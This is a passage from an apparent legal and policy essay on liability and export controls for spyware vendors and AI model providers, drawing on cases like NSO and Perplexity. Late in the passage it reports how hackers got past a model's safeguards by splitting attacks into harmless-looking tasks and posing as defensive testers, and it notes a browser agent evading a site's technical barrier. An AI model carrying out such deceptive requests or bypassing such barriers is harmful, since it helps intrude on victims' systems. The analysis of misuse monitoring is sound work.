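Most of the harm spyware does to its victims is not physical. Novo lists the cost of new devices and therapy, time off work, and the loss of sources who no longer trust a journalist. Under the economic loss rule, American negligence law rarely compensates people for losing money if nobody has injured them or damaged their property. It also compensates emotional distress only in narrow circumstances. If the police read a journalist's messages and beat one of her sources, the source has a much easier claim than the journalist.

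The economic loss rule could also defeat a negligence claim by a company like WhatsApp. WhatsApp could recover what the attacks had cost it because the CFAA allows claims for such losses. The rule would probably bar a negligence claim for the same money, since NSO did not physically damage WhatsApp's servers.

California's standard verdict form for dangerous activities lists lost earnings and mental suffering, as Novo notes. But a plaintiff must first show harm to an interest the law protects, and copying her messages may not be enough. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that a former employee's mass emails were not a trespass to Intel's computers, because they neither damaged the machines nor stopped them working properly.

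Ramakrishnan wants courts to fill part of this gap. He proposes that developers should have a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. The duty would cover financial and emotional harm. He would not extend it to everyone who helps others commit fraud, because that would include ordinary coding teachers. Under his approach, a provider might owe the journalist a duty if its agent broke into her email, but probably not if its model only taught the officer how to do it. No court has yet adopted the proposal.

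Section 1030(g) of the CFAA lets victims of hacking sue, but not for "the negligent design or manufacture" of hardware, software or firmware. A journalist therefore could not use the CFAA to sue a model provider for carelessly building a model that too readily carries out requests to hack. This restriction applies only to suits under the CFAA, so a negligence claim under state law can still go ahead. It also does not protect a vendor that deliberately designs software to break into phones.

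Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) is a more general defence. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A model provider might invoke it if its model only found and quoted a web page that revealed a source's name. The defence is weaker when the model works out the name from call records, because the provider's own system has created the information. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 does not protect text that AI generates, though the Court has not ruled on the question. The defence is weaker still when an agent breaks into an account, because that is not publishing. Courts have also allowed some claims about a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged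 reckless driving.

### Proposals to write the duty into law

Brackett and Roberts approach spyware through liability for insecure software, but they would not create a new claim against spyware vendors. Their proposal concerns the companies whose products the vendors attack, such as Apple and WhatsApp. A company would gain a safe harbour, or protection from lawsuits over spyware infections, if it did four things:

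- detect attacks and warn the people targeted;
- share information with researchers and other companies;
- offer stronger security settings to users at high risk;
- quickly repair the flaws that spyware exploits.

An agency such as the Federal Trade Commission could certify that it had done so. Brackett and Roberts reason that these companies can see attacks that victims cannot, and that nobody else can repair their software. They accept that no company can keep out every attacker with a government's resources.

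The plan's weakness is that a safe harbour does little for companies that victims can hardly sue anyway. The safe harbour would matter more if legislators also made software companies liable for poor security, as several earlier proposals would. One, from a US commission on cybersecurity, would have required companies to patch flaws within 90 days and capped damages at 15% of annual revenue. A similar arrangement for AI could protect providers that watch for misuse and warn its targets, though Brackett and Roberts do not suggest one.

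The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a model bill of July 2026 that state legislatures can adopt. It defines the most capable AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. To decide whether a model is defective, a court would consider how well its safeguards resist foreseeable misuse and how thoroughly the developer tested it, among other things. Developers would have to keep their test results and logs for six years. If a developer failed to produce these records, the court could assume they were unfavorable to it. A similar rule might have hurt NSO, which withheld its source code in the WhatsApp case.

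Under the bill, a developer is not the manufacturer if someone else substantially altered the model and the alteration caused the harm. But the developer has to prove this, and the exception does not cover changes that the developer should have known its release would enable. Users can often strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so its developer could seldom rely on the exception. The bill would also let victims recover their whole loss from any company in the supply chain that helped cause it.

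The bill would help the journalist less than its breadth suggests. It does not list the kinds of harm that count, so a state's existing limits on claims for financial and emotional losses might still apply. It excludes models that a company builds and deploys for a single, well-defined task, and a provider might argue that this exclusion covers a system that only analyses call records. The bill also does not cover ordinary spyware that follows fixed rules.

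Legislators have taken up similar ideas but enacted more modest measures. California's AB 316, a 2025 law, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It does not create strict liability, as Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* explains, and a company can still argue that it took reasonable precautions. Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act, enacted in 2026, requires large developers to disclose their safety practices, report serious incidents and undergo independent audits from January 1, 2027, according to the news site MeriTalk SLG.

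Several bills would go further:

- The Illinois General Assembly's *AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would let people sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. A customer that substantially changed the system, or deliberately misused it in breach of the warranty, could be liable as if it were the developer. The bill went to a Senate panel on AI and social media in February.
- The Maryland General Assembly's *Civil Actions* (2026), introduced in the same month, would also allow claims against developers, and in some circumstances against the customer instead.
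- The Vermont General Assembly's *H.792* (2026) would treat generative AI systems as products.
- In Congress, the AI LEAD Act of 2025 would create a federal right to sue. It includes strict liability for unreasonably dangerous or defective AI products, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. It was still only a proposal when Ramakrishnan wrote about it in 2026.

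Under the Illinois bill's rule on misuse, if a police customer broke a written promise not to target journalists, the victim could sue the police force as though it had developed the model, unless the force had immunity.

### The European directive

The European Union has already settled some of the questions that divide American courts. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over a network. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so some open-weight models may not be covered.

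An injured person has to prove a defect, her damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must take account of its reasonably foreseeable use. Because the test depends on the public's expectations, a victim should not lose merely because the product met the expectations of the police who bought it. A provider that still controls its model after the sale, for example by updating it, is also responsible for defects that arise later.

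Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so WhatsApp could not use it. They can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property they did not use only for work, and for the destruction or corruption of data they did not use professionally. Pegasus usually copies data and leaves the originals intact, and a journalist's notes are professional data. According to the directive's introductory text, a breach of privacy does not by itself give rise to liability. A journalist would have a claim if the surveillance made her ill, but probably not if it only exposed her sources.

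The rule on third parties helps victims more. If a defect and another person's act together cause the damage, that person's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. A provider whose defective model helped the police find and injure a source could not reduce the source's compensation by blaming the police, though it might be able to recover some of the money from the police. The source would still have to prove that the model was defective.

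This rule may apply more easily to phone and app makers than to spyware vendors. A security hole that lets an attacker in is a recognisable defect, whereas Pegasus does what NSO built it to do. The safe harbour that Brackett and Roberts propose for Britain and the United States would protect phone and app makers, but it would not bind European courts.

The directive does not replace national negligence law. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but it abandoned the plan in 2025.

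### What could count as reasonable care

A provider accused of negligence will want to show that it did what careful companies do. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, already carry legal weight for this reason. A court can use such a standard to judge what was reasonable even though no statute requires anyone to follow it.

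A company can be negligent even if it takes the same precautions as the rest of its industry. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their cargo in a storm. The crews could have received a weather warning by radio, but the tugs had no working receivers. Few other tugs carried receivers either, but the court found the owners at fault because a radio cost little compared with the cargo. A model provider could likewise be negligent for omitting an inexpensive check on police customers, even if none of its competitors made one.

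Both sides can also use safety measures as evidence. Suppose a developer removes material about cyberattacks from a model's training data, which makes the model somewhat worse at hacking, and then releases the weights. The developer could tell a jury that it gave up some performance to make misuse harder. A victim of hacking done with the model could answer that the developer foresaw the danger but still released a model that could be used for hacking, and that users may be able to restore some of the lost skill by training the open-weight model further.

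A company's public promises may matter too. Ramakrishnan cites voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, which included testing their models for misuse and national security risks. If a company broke such a promise, a plaintiff could use the promise to show that the precaution was feasible and that the company thought it worthwhile, though breaking it would not by itself make the company liable. Ramakrishnan would go further and let courts base a duty of care partly on these commitments.

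Ramakrishnan also warns that lawsuits can discourage companies from testing for risks. A test that reveals a risk helps a plaintiff prove that the company knew about it, and may expose the company to punitive damages. A developer that tests less creates fewer damaging documents. He therefore wants regulators or independent experts to check models before anyone is hurt, rather than leaving this to the courts. The audits that Illinois will require could serve that purpose, but only if they cover the right risks. An auditor who examines how a model behaves in a laboratory may not check which police forces the provider sells it to.

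## The view that export licences, not lawsuits, should govern suppliers

A fifth view is that export licensing agencies, rather than judges or juries, should decide who may buy a dangerous tool. These agencies routinely check which police forces a company sells to. On this view, the supplier's duty is to apply honestly and keep to the terms of its licence.

The argument for licences is mostly about what courts and governments can each find out. A court sees only the evidence the two sides can produce, while a government can ask its intelligence services whether a foreign police force tortures people and act on the answer without publishing it. A government can also judge whether refusing an ally would send that ally to a less scrupulous seller, a question poorly suited to a jury. A licensing agency also decides before anyone gets hurt, whereas the lawsuit against Cisco took 15 years and never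 reached trial.

American judges sometimes accept part of this argument. In *Corrie v. Caterpillar* (2007), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit over bulldozers that the Israeli army had used to demolish Palestinian homes. One of the bulldozers had killed an American protester, Rachel Corrie. The US government had paid for the bulldozers, so a ruling against their manufacturer would have called American foreign policy into question. An export licence is a weaker form of approval than payment, because it may show only that the government did not object.

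### What the Wassenaar Arrangement controls

Most national controls on spyware start from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states, including the United States and Russia, agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses). They change the lists by consensus. Each state writes the lists into its own law and decides licence applications itself, because the Arrangement has no licensing office or court. The European Union's list, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2016)616* (2021), implements Wassenaar's lists and those of the nuclear, missile and chemical weapons regimes.

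In December 2013 the members added entries on intrusion software. They defined it as software that is specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and that also extracts data, changes data, or alters how a program runs so that the program follows outside instructions.

Pegasus fits that definition once it is on a phone. But the 2013 entries control the systems behind intrusion software, not the intrusion software itself. Slides by the Wassenaar Arrangement describe these as systems "for the generation, command and control or delivery" of such software. Entry 4.A.5 covers equipment, entry 4.D.4 covers software, and another entry covers technology for developing intrusion software. In NSO's case, the controlled items would include the dashboard and the servers that deliver the attack. If the members had also controlled intrusion software, a journalist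 who flew abroad with an infected phone might have been exporting a controlled item.

The members also listed some systems that monitor internet traffic across a whole network. Access Now noted that the listing covers only systems that can map people's relationships from the traffic they intercept, which only specialised products can do. It saw no sign that the wording would cover ordinary lawful interception systems, although sales of these to repressive governments had repeatedly caused controversy. A product like Amesys's Eagle might therefore need a licence only if it can map relationships in this way.

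*Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) observes that the intrusion entries also implicitly involve software vulnerabilities and exploits, which nobody had regulated before. A researcher in Paris who finds a flaw in an American phone may have to show the manufacturer how to exploit it, and that explanation could count as controlled technology. When the US government proposed rules based on the entries in 2015, security companies objected so strongly that the government went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate.

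The members first narrowed the wording, replacing "operation or communication with" with "command and control". In 2017 they exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. They also exempted software that only delivers updates authorised by the owner or administrator of the receiving system. These exemptions protect defensive research. A company whose AI model finds a flaw could rely on the disclosure exemption when it reports the flaw to a manufacturer abroad. Neither exemption helps a vendor that sells the same flaw to a police force for use in attacks.

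### How the United States, Europe and Israel apply the rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, brought the intrusion entries into American law in 2022. An exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports lets companies export many cybersecurity tools without applying for a licence. It does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool against a computer system without its owner's permission, so police spyware is very unlikely to qualify.

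The EU's export rules go beyond the Wassenaar list. The European Commission (2016) proposed them partly to stop buyers from using digital surveillance and hacking tools to violate human rights. The resulting Regulation 2021/821 also covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items. It defines cyber-surveillance items as dual-use items specially designed to enable covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. An exporter needs a licence for unlisted items if its national authority has told it that the customer may use them for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that learns of such a purpose through its own checks must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

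Israel does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement but uses its dual-use list. A 2007 Israeli law requires vendors to get permission both to market and to export defence products. After the 2021 Pegasus revelations, Israel reportedly cut the number of countries to which companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. It also made buyers sign a stricter promise to use such tools only against terrorism and serious crime.

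The American sanction against NSO restricts what others may supply to the company, whereas a licence to sell spyware would govern what it supplies to others. In November 2021 BIS put NSO and another Israeli vendor, Candiru, on its Entity List. Anyone who wants to send American goods, software or technology to a listed company needs a licence, and BIS reviews applications for these two with a "presumption of denial", according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021). The listing may make their spyware harder to build, but it does not stop either company from selling it to a foreign government. Both companies still appear to be on the list.

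A listed company may be able to trade through businesses it owns, and spyware vendors often operate through networks of companies in several countries. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote a rule to extend the restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies, but soon suspended it. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027.

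Listing is also a political choice. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that by June 2026 a US government panel had approved adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the list, including the AI developer DeepSeek, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing. Supporters of licensing could call that a foreign policy judgement that courts cannot make, but it would be less reassuring to a victim waiting for the government to list a spyware vendor. Masnick reported in Techdirt's *entity list* that lawmakers asked Commerce in September to list Appin, an Indian company accused of hacking for hire.

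In February 2024 Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process, a series of talks among states, companies and campaigners about commercial hacking tools. They wanted governments to agree on rules for buying the tools as well as selling them. More than 20 states endorsed a code of practice in Paris in April 2025. Under the code, states should control exports with human rights in mind and supervise how their own agencies use the tools. The code is voluntary, and Israel did not endorse it. A court could still use it as evidence of what a careful seller does, much as courts might use a voluntary technical standard.

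### Whether an AI model fits the present wording

The entries on intrusion software do not mention AI. A provider that supplies a model to a police force in another country may need a licence, depending on what the provider designed the model to do and whether the police receive a copy.

A general-purpose model can write exploits, but its developer, like the inventor of a programming language, did not specially design it to generate or deliver intrusion software. Such a model therefore probably falls outside the export-control entries.

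Claude Mythos 5 is a harder case. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Mythos can find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model. It shares its underlying model with Fable 5, which Anthropic offers to the public, but has fewer safeguards. Anthropic released it only to selected partners for defensive work. Having fewer safeguards makes Mythos easier to use for hacking, but doesn't mean it was designed for that purpose. A regulator could still argue that Anthropic had adapted the model for work that includes generating intrusion software.

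The wording fits much better if a provider trains a model to write exploits for particular phones and packages it with software that delivers the exploits and controls the infected devices. That package has the same function as NSO's dashboard and servers. The model's weights, or trained parameters, are harder to classify on their own. Control lists separate software from technology, which they define as the specific information needed to develop, produce or use something. The United States put model weights under technology when it briefly listed them. A hacking model's weights might therefore need a licence only if they counted as technology for developing intrusion software.

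A model tuned to find a journalist's sources in call records does not break into anything, so the intrusion entries do not apply. The EU clause might apply, because it covers "analysing" data from telecommunication systems. The exporter would probably argue that it built the tool to sort records the police already held, not for covert surveillance. That argument would be weak if the exporter had promised in its sales documents to reveal reporters' sources without their knowledge.

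| What the foreign police force gets | Wassenaar entries on intrusion software | EU clause on cyber-surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model on its own servers | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| A model packaged with tools for breaking into phones | Probably covered | Rarely needed, since the EU list includes the Wassenaar entries |
| A model tuned to find sources in call records | Not covered | Possibly covered |
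| An open-weight model that anyone can download | Generally not covered, because the lists exclude material in the public domain | Unlikely to be covered |
| Access to a hosted model | Doubtful even for a hacking model, because the police never receive it | Doubtful, though EU law counts making software available electronically as an export |

The rules in the last two rows give suppliers an odd incentive. A provider that sells a hacking model to one foreign agency may need a licence, but it could avoid that requirement by publishing the weights for everyone. It might also avoid the requirement by keeping the model on its own servers and selling access.

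### American controls on models since January 2025

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration created export-control entry 4E091 for model weights. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations whose weights were not public (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* also extended to some weights produced abroad. An officer applying this test would count the operations used in training, without considering the model's hacking ability or the customer's intended use.

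The entry never had practical effect. Companies were due to start complying on May 15, 2025, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), but the Trump administration announced two days earlier that it was rescinding the rule. The text remained in the regulations until BIS removed it on November 19, 2026.

In June 2026, while that unenforced entry was still in the regulations, Commerce ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the order's legal basis. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter cited a rule on military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but it applied to foreign nationals from every country and did not specify what military or intelligence uses the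 models enabled.

The harder legal question is whether a foreigner who sends a prompt and reads the answer has received an export. BIS treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a user of a hosted model never sees its weights or source code. BIS had said in 2016 that potential access to technology was not a release, and it had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

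Commerce could reply that customers can copy much of a model's ability by distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with reverse engineering. Anyone who has a compiled program can, with effort, work out some of its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the compiled program as releasing the source code. By the same reasoning, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model an export.

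Commerce might have had a better argument if it had focused on what the models write. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that American rules define technology as information necessary for developing or using controlled items. If a foreign officer uses a model to learn how to build a system for delivering spyware, the model's answer could be an export. This would be difficult to administer because a provider cannot apply for a licence for an answer its model has not yet written, and export rules assume that someone transfers fixed information to a known recipient, as an analysis in Just Security points out.

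The dispute also tested the claim that governments make better-informed decisions. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, described the matter as far more serious and said the technique could make a cyber weapon work. In a lawsuit, a judge would have required both sides to produce evidence.

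The order did, however, stop access within hours, and Commerce lifted it after 18 days. No court case in this field has moved nearly as fast. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's commitments included proactively detecting and addressing security risks. Anthropic also trained a new safety filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government had obtained real changes, even if its legal authority was doubtful.

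By December 2026 the American control list no longer had a specific entry for model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could still send another letter about a particular model, restrict exports to listed companies or military intelligence agencies, or apply the cybersecurity entries to a model packaged for hacking. Its main new control, set out in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the exact threshold and notes that it applies to linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid it just by spreading the work across several buildings.

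These measures are mainly meant to keep computing power and hacking skills from America's rivals, so they do little for a journalist when police in a friendly country want to find her sources. Export controls also do not apply when a provider supplies its own country's police.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote access to controlled American technology. Rozenshtein reads the bill as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such access. Any system for licensing model weights would also face constitutional questions. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, is unsure whether weights count as speech but would still build free-speech protections into the system.

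### What a licence does to a supplier's liability

An export licence allows a company to send something abroad, but it does not authorise the customer to break into a phone, and one country's licence cannot make hacking lawful in another. Israel's licences for Pegasus played no part in Judge Hamilton's findings against NSO.

Official approval does not usually defeat a negligence or product liability claim in the United States either. Courts generally treat safety rules as a minimum, so a jury may decide that a careful company would have done more. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician who had lost an arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug sued the manufacturer, which argued that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved its warning label. The Supreme Court upheld her $6.7 million award, finding that Congress had not meant FDA approval to replace lawsuits under state law.

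Congress can change that result by statute. A year earlier, in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the Court had blocked claims over a heart catheter that burst, because the medical device statute barred states from adding their own safety requirements to devices that the FDA had individually approved. People who want licences to replace lawsuits would need a similar law. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, but would also override state AI laws and let Washington block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. How much such a law protected providers would depend on whether the state laws it overrode included ordinary negligence law.

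A supplier that exports without a required licence may be negligent for that reason alone. In many American states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence if the law exists to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm she suffered. A victim of spyware would have difficulty meeting that condition, since American export law mainly protects national security and foreign policy. The EU clause would suit her better because it names internal repression and human rights violations. German law has a similar principle, so a victim of Turkish surveillance might try to use it if a court convicted FinFisher's former managers of exporting without a licence. She would still have to show that the export led to her injury.

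A licence file can also show what the supplier knew. An application normally names the customer and the intended use, and a European exporter that learns its product is intended for repression must report it. If the sales manager in the earlier example wrote in her application that the police force had tortured journalists, she could not later tell a French court that she had never heard of the torture. If the agency granted the licence on condition that she check the force's searches and she never did, the condition would be strong evidence that she had been careless.

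The same file might help the supplier if the government approved the sale after a full and honest application. The supplier could argue that officials with access to secret intelligence had seen no reason to refuse. That is a fair point about what the supplier believed, but only to the extent that the officials were judging the danger to journalists. They may have approved the sale to please an ally. The victim may also never see the file, because governments treat such papers as secret, and Israel has restricted what NSO can disclose in court.

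### Abuses under licensed sales

Critics of this view point to the industry's record under export licensing. Israel licensed NSO's sales throughout the years when researchers were finding Pegasus on the phones of journalists and activists. Greece confirmed in 2022 that it had licensed the export of Predator to Madagascar, whose government has a poor record on press freedom. The following year, a European Parliament inquiry strongly criticised how Greece and Cyprus had applied EU export rules to spyware.

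Defenders of licensing reply that it would have worked if these governments had enforced their rules better. They can point to Israel's decision to shorten its list of countries in 2021, though that came only after public pressure. An agency could also demand much more from vendors than Israel seems to have done, for example by refusing to license a system like Pegasus until the vendor could inspect the logs without the customer's permission.

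That reply does not explain what happened with Saudi Arabia. Ronen Bergman and Mark Mazzetti reported in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2022 that Israel's defence ministry had declined to renew the kingdom's licence for Pegasus in 2020 because of abuses. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman called the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and the Saudis soon regained access. If the report is right, officials had recognised the abuses, and the government overruled them to protect foreign relations. Better enforcement would not have helped, because the government was using the discretion that supporters of licensing want it to have.

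Licensing also does nothing for people who have already been harmed. Refusing a licence may protect journalists in future, but past victims still need a court to get compensation unless the government pays it, even in a country whose licensing officers make few mistakes.

Licensing may nevertheless suit hosted models better than it has suited spyware. An agency could require the provider to keep records of a police customer's requests and to cut off access after confirmed abuse. The June order showed that a provider can cut off access in hours. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it has no such control. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can then work only at other chokepoints. Chips are one, but a police force that already has enough chips, or rents them in its own country, can keep running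 the model whatever the licensing agency decides.

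## Whether the model provider operates the tool and knows of the misuse

Judge Hamilton held NSO liable without deciding whether NSO or its customers operated Pegasus, because she thought the CFAA's conspiracy provision covered NSO either way. A provider that sells a general-purpose model has usually not agreed with anyone to hack anything, so a court asked to hold it liable would have to look more closely at what the provider did and knew.

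### Five kinds of control

A supplier looks more like a participant in a break-in if it runs the software, chooses the method, adapts the tool when a target's defences change, helps the operator carry out the break-in, or lets the break-in continue when it could stop it. None of these facts is enough alone. For example, a cloud company runs its customers' software without taking part in what they do with it.

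| | Hosted model | Model on the customer's servers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the software | The provider | The customer or its contractor | Whoever downloads it, or a cloud company |
| Chooses the method | The model, within the customer's request | The model, within the customer's request | The model, within the user's request |
| Adapts to defences | The model during a task; the provider when it retrains the model | The model during a task; the provider only through new versions | The model during a task; users who retrain it |
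| Supports the operator | Often | Often, especially during installation | Rarely |
| Can stop a job under way | The provider or the customer | The customer or its contractor | The user, or a cloud company |

A model makes much the same choices about how to break in whether it runs on a police server or the provider's. Pegasus also picks the exploit for each phone, but from a stock that NSO's engineers wrote for that purpose. A general-purpose model works out its method during the task, and nobody trained it with that target in mind. The provider can therefore say that none of its staff chose how to get into the journalist's email. The journalist can answer that the officer didn't choose either, because he only asked for her messages and left the rest to the product. Her answer is strong if the provider trained the model for break-ins, but weak if the model can hack mainly because it can program.

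The nearest American ruling on AI agents suggests that a provider can be the intruder even when a user asks for the task. In March 2026, as Wu recounts, a federal court ordered the AI company Perplexity to stop its browser agent from shopping on Amazon for Amazon customers. The court found strong evidence that Perplexity was accessing the customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The browser was installed on the customers' computers, so the ruling did not depend on the agent running entirely on Perplexity's servers.

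Two other facts counted against Perplexity. Amazon had told it to stop, and Amazon alleged that Perplexity released an update that got around a new technical barrier within a day. Mondaq relates the appeal to *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a company broke the CFAA by continuing to enter Facebook accounts after Facebook had objected, even though the users consented. In *AI Agents and the CFAA*, Kerr (2026) pointed out that the Perplexity case was only at the preliminary injunction stage when the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal in June. The case is also a limited precedent for the journalist because Perplexity designed its agent to use websites like Amazon's and knew that it did so, unlike a provider whose model breaks into an email company that nobody at the provider has heard of.

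According to Just Security, the more closely a defendant's help fits the unlawful act, the more readily a judge or jury will infer that the defendant meant to assist it. A hosted model can give an officer more detailed help than any support desk, but the provider's employees may never read that help, and it would be odd to infer a company's purpose from advice its employees didn't know about. An engineer who reads the record of a failed search for a named reporter's sources and then fixes the search is much easier to call a participant.

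In a hacking case, a provider's power to stop a job would matter mainly after a warning, when the provider has to explain why it did not use that power. In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court found no general duty to cut off customers who misuse a service. Under copyright law, however, a company that profits directly from infringement and could prevent it may be liable even without knowing about it. A provider with a paid police contract and the ability to end access might meet both conditions, but the CFAA does not contain this rule.

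Judged by these five facts, a hosted provider is the most involved in the break-in and the developer of an open-weight model is the least involved. Specialised work for a customer can reverse that order. For example, a provider that tunes a model for a police force, installs it on the force's servers and sends engineers every month may be more involved than one whose hosted model an anonymous criminal used for an afternoon.

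### Misuse that providers have reported

The best public evidence of what providers can see is their own threat reports. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group had used Claude for espionage, and it was highly confident that the group worked for the Chinese state. Porcaro writes that the hackers tried to compromise American government systems, among other targets.

Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. A group of hackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic spent about ten days investigating the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it identified them, and it notified victims and the authorities. It estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six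 important decisions in each intrusion. The hackers had got past the safeguards by splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks and telling the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. The model also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

Anthropic's hosted model did about as much of the work as any tool could do for a customer, but Anthropic did not know this at first. NSO vets its customers and sells them licences for intelligence work. Anthropic had done neither with this group, and the hackers had lied about who they were. Its position changed once it noticed the activity. While a provider keeps suspicious accounts open to learn the extent of a campaign, it is knowingly serving people who may be attacking someone. Investigators have good reasons to keep the accounts open, and a court would probably consider how long they did so and whether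 the provider warned the victims.

Criminals have used hosted models in much the same way. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to work out how much ransom to demand. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts and built a filter to detect similar activity.

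The cases in OpenAI's reports are closer to the example of the police force and the journalist. In October 2025, OpenAI described a user, apparently connected to a Chinese government body, who had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for tracking the movements of Uyghurs and other people by comparing travel bookings with police records. OpenAI banned the account. It had no evidence that ChatGPT had done any of the tracking or that anyone had built the system. In February 2026, it reported that the user of an account linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked for a plan to discredit Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later asked for help editing progress reports, which described the operation in some detail and suggested that it had gone ahead with other tools.

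The developer of an open-weight model would not receive even that. In November 2025 Google described malware that Russian military hackers had used against Ukraine. The malware got its instructions from Qwen, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing and running models. Alibaba would not have seen who was querying the model or why, and Hugging Face was better placed to notice the misuse.

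Providers choose what to put in these reports and can only report the misuse they catch. But the reports make it difficult for a hosted provider to argue that it cannot know what its customers do. Anthropic could reconstruct a spy agency's work in enough detail to count the agency's decisions. A journalist's lawyer would ask why the provider could not do the same for a police force that is an identified customer and is billed every year.

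### How access rules change what a provider knows

Identity checks help a provider only if a customer's identity indicates the risk of misuse. In February 2026, OpenAI began asking some users to verify their identity before using its models for more sensitive security work. Such a check would deter a criminal who wants to stay anonymous, but a police force that intends to misuse the models could easily pass it by giving its real identity.

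Checks also fail against people who lie. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, yet it said in February 2026 that three Chinese AI developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect the model's answers. If a provider bans an account and the same people return under another name, the provider's knowledge of the first account does not automatically extend to the second. A plaintiff would have to show that the provider had connected the two accounts or deliberately avoided doing so.

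A provider that releases a model capable of hacking to a few dozen selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos, knows each customer and the purpose of each agreement. This reduces misuse, but it also removes the best defence available to a provider with millions of users, which is that it treated the wrongdoer like everyone else. If a partner used the model to break into journalists' accounts, the provider could not say that it had barely known the customer. Government warnings can also weaken a provider's defence. According to Lawfare, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the US government's request in mid-2026. After such a request, it is hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen serious misuse.

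Courts in spyware cases have not had to decide whether a company knows about misuse that only its monitoring software has detected. Suppose a filter scans 100 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 involve serious misuse. It catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag 900 real cases and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. A flag that nobody has read is therefore poor evidence that the company knew of any misuse. If the same filter scanned only the 500 requests a day sent by one police force, it would produce a false alarm about every other day, and one employee could read every flagged request.

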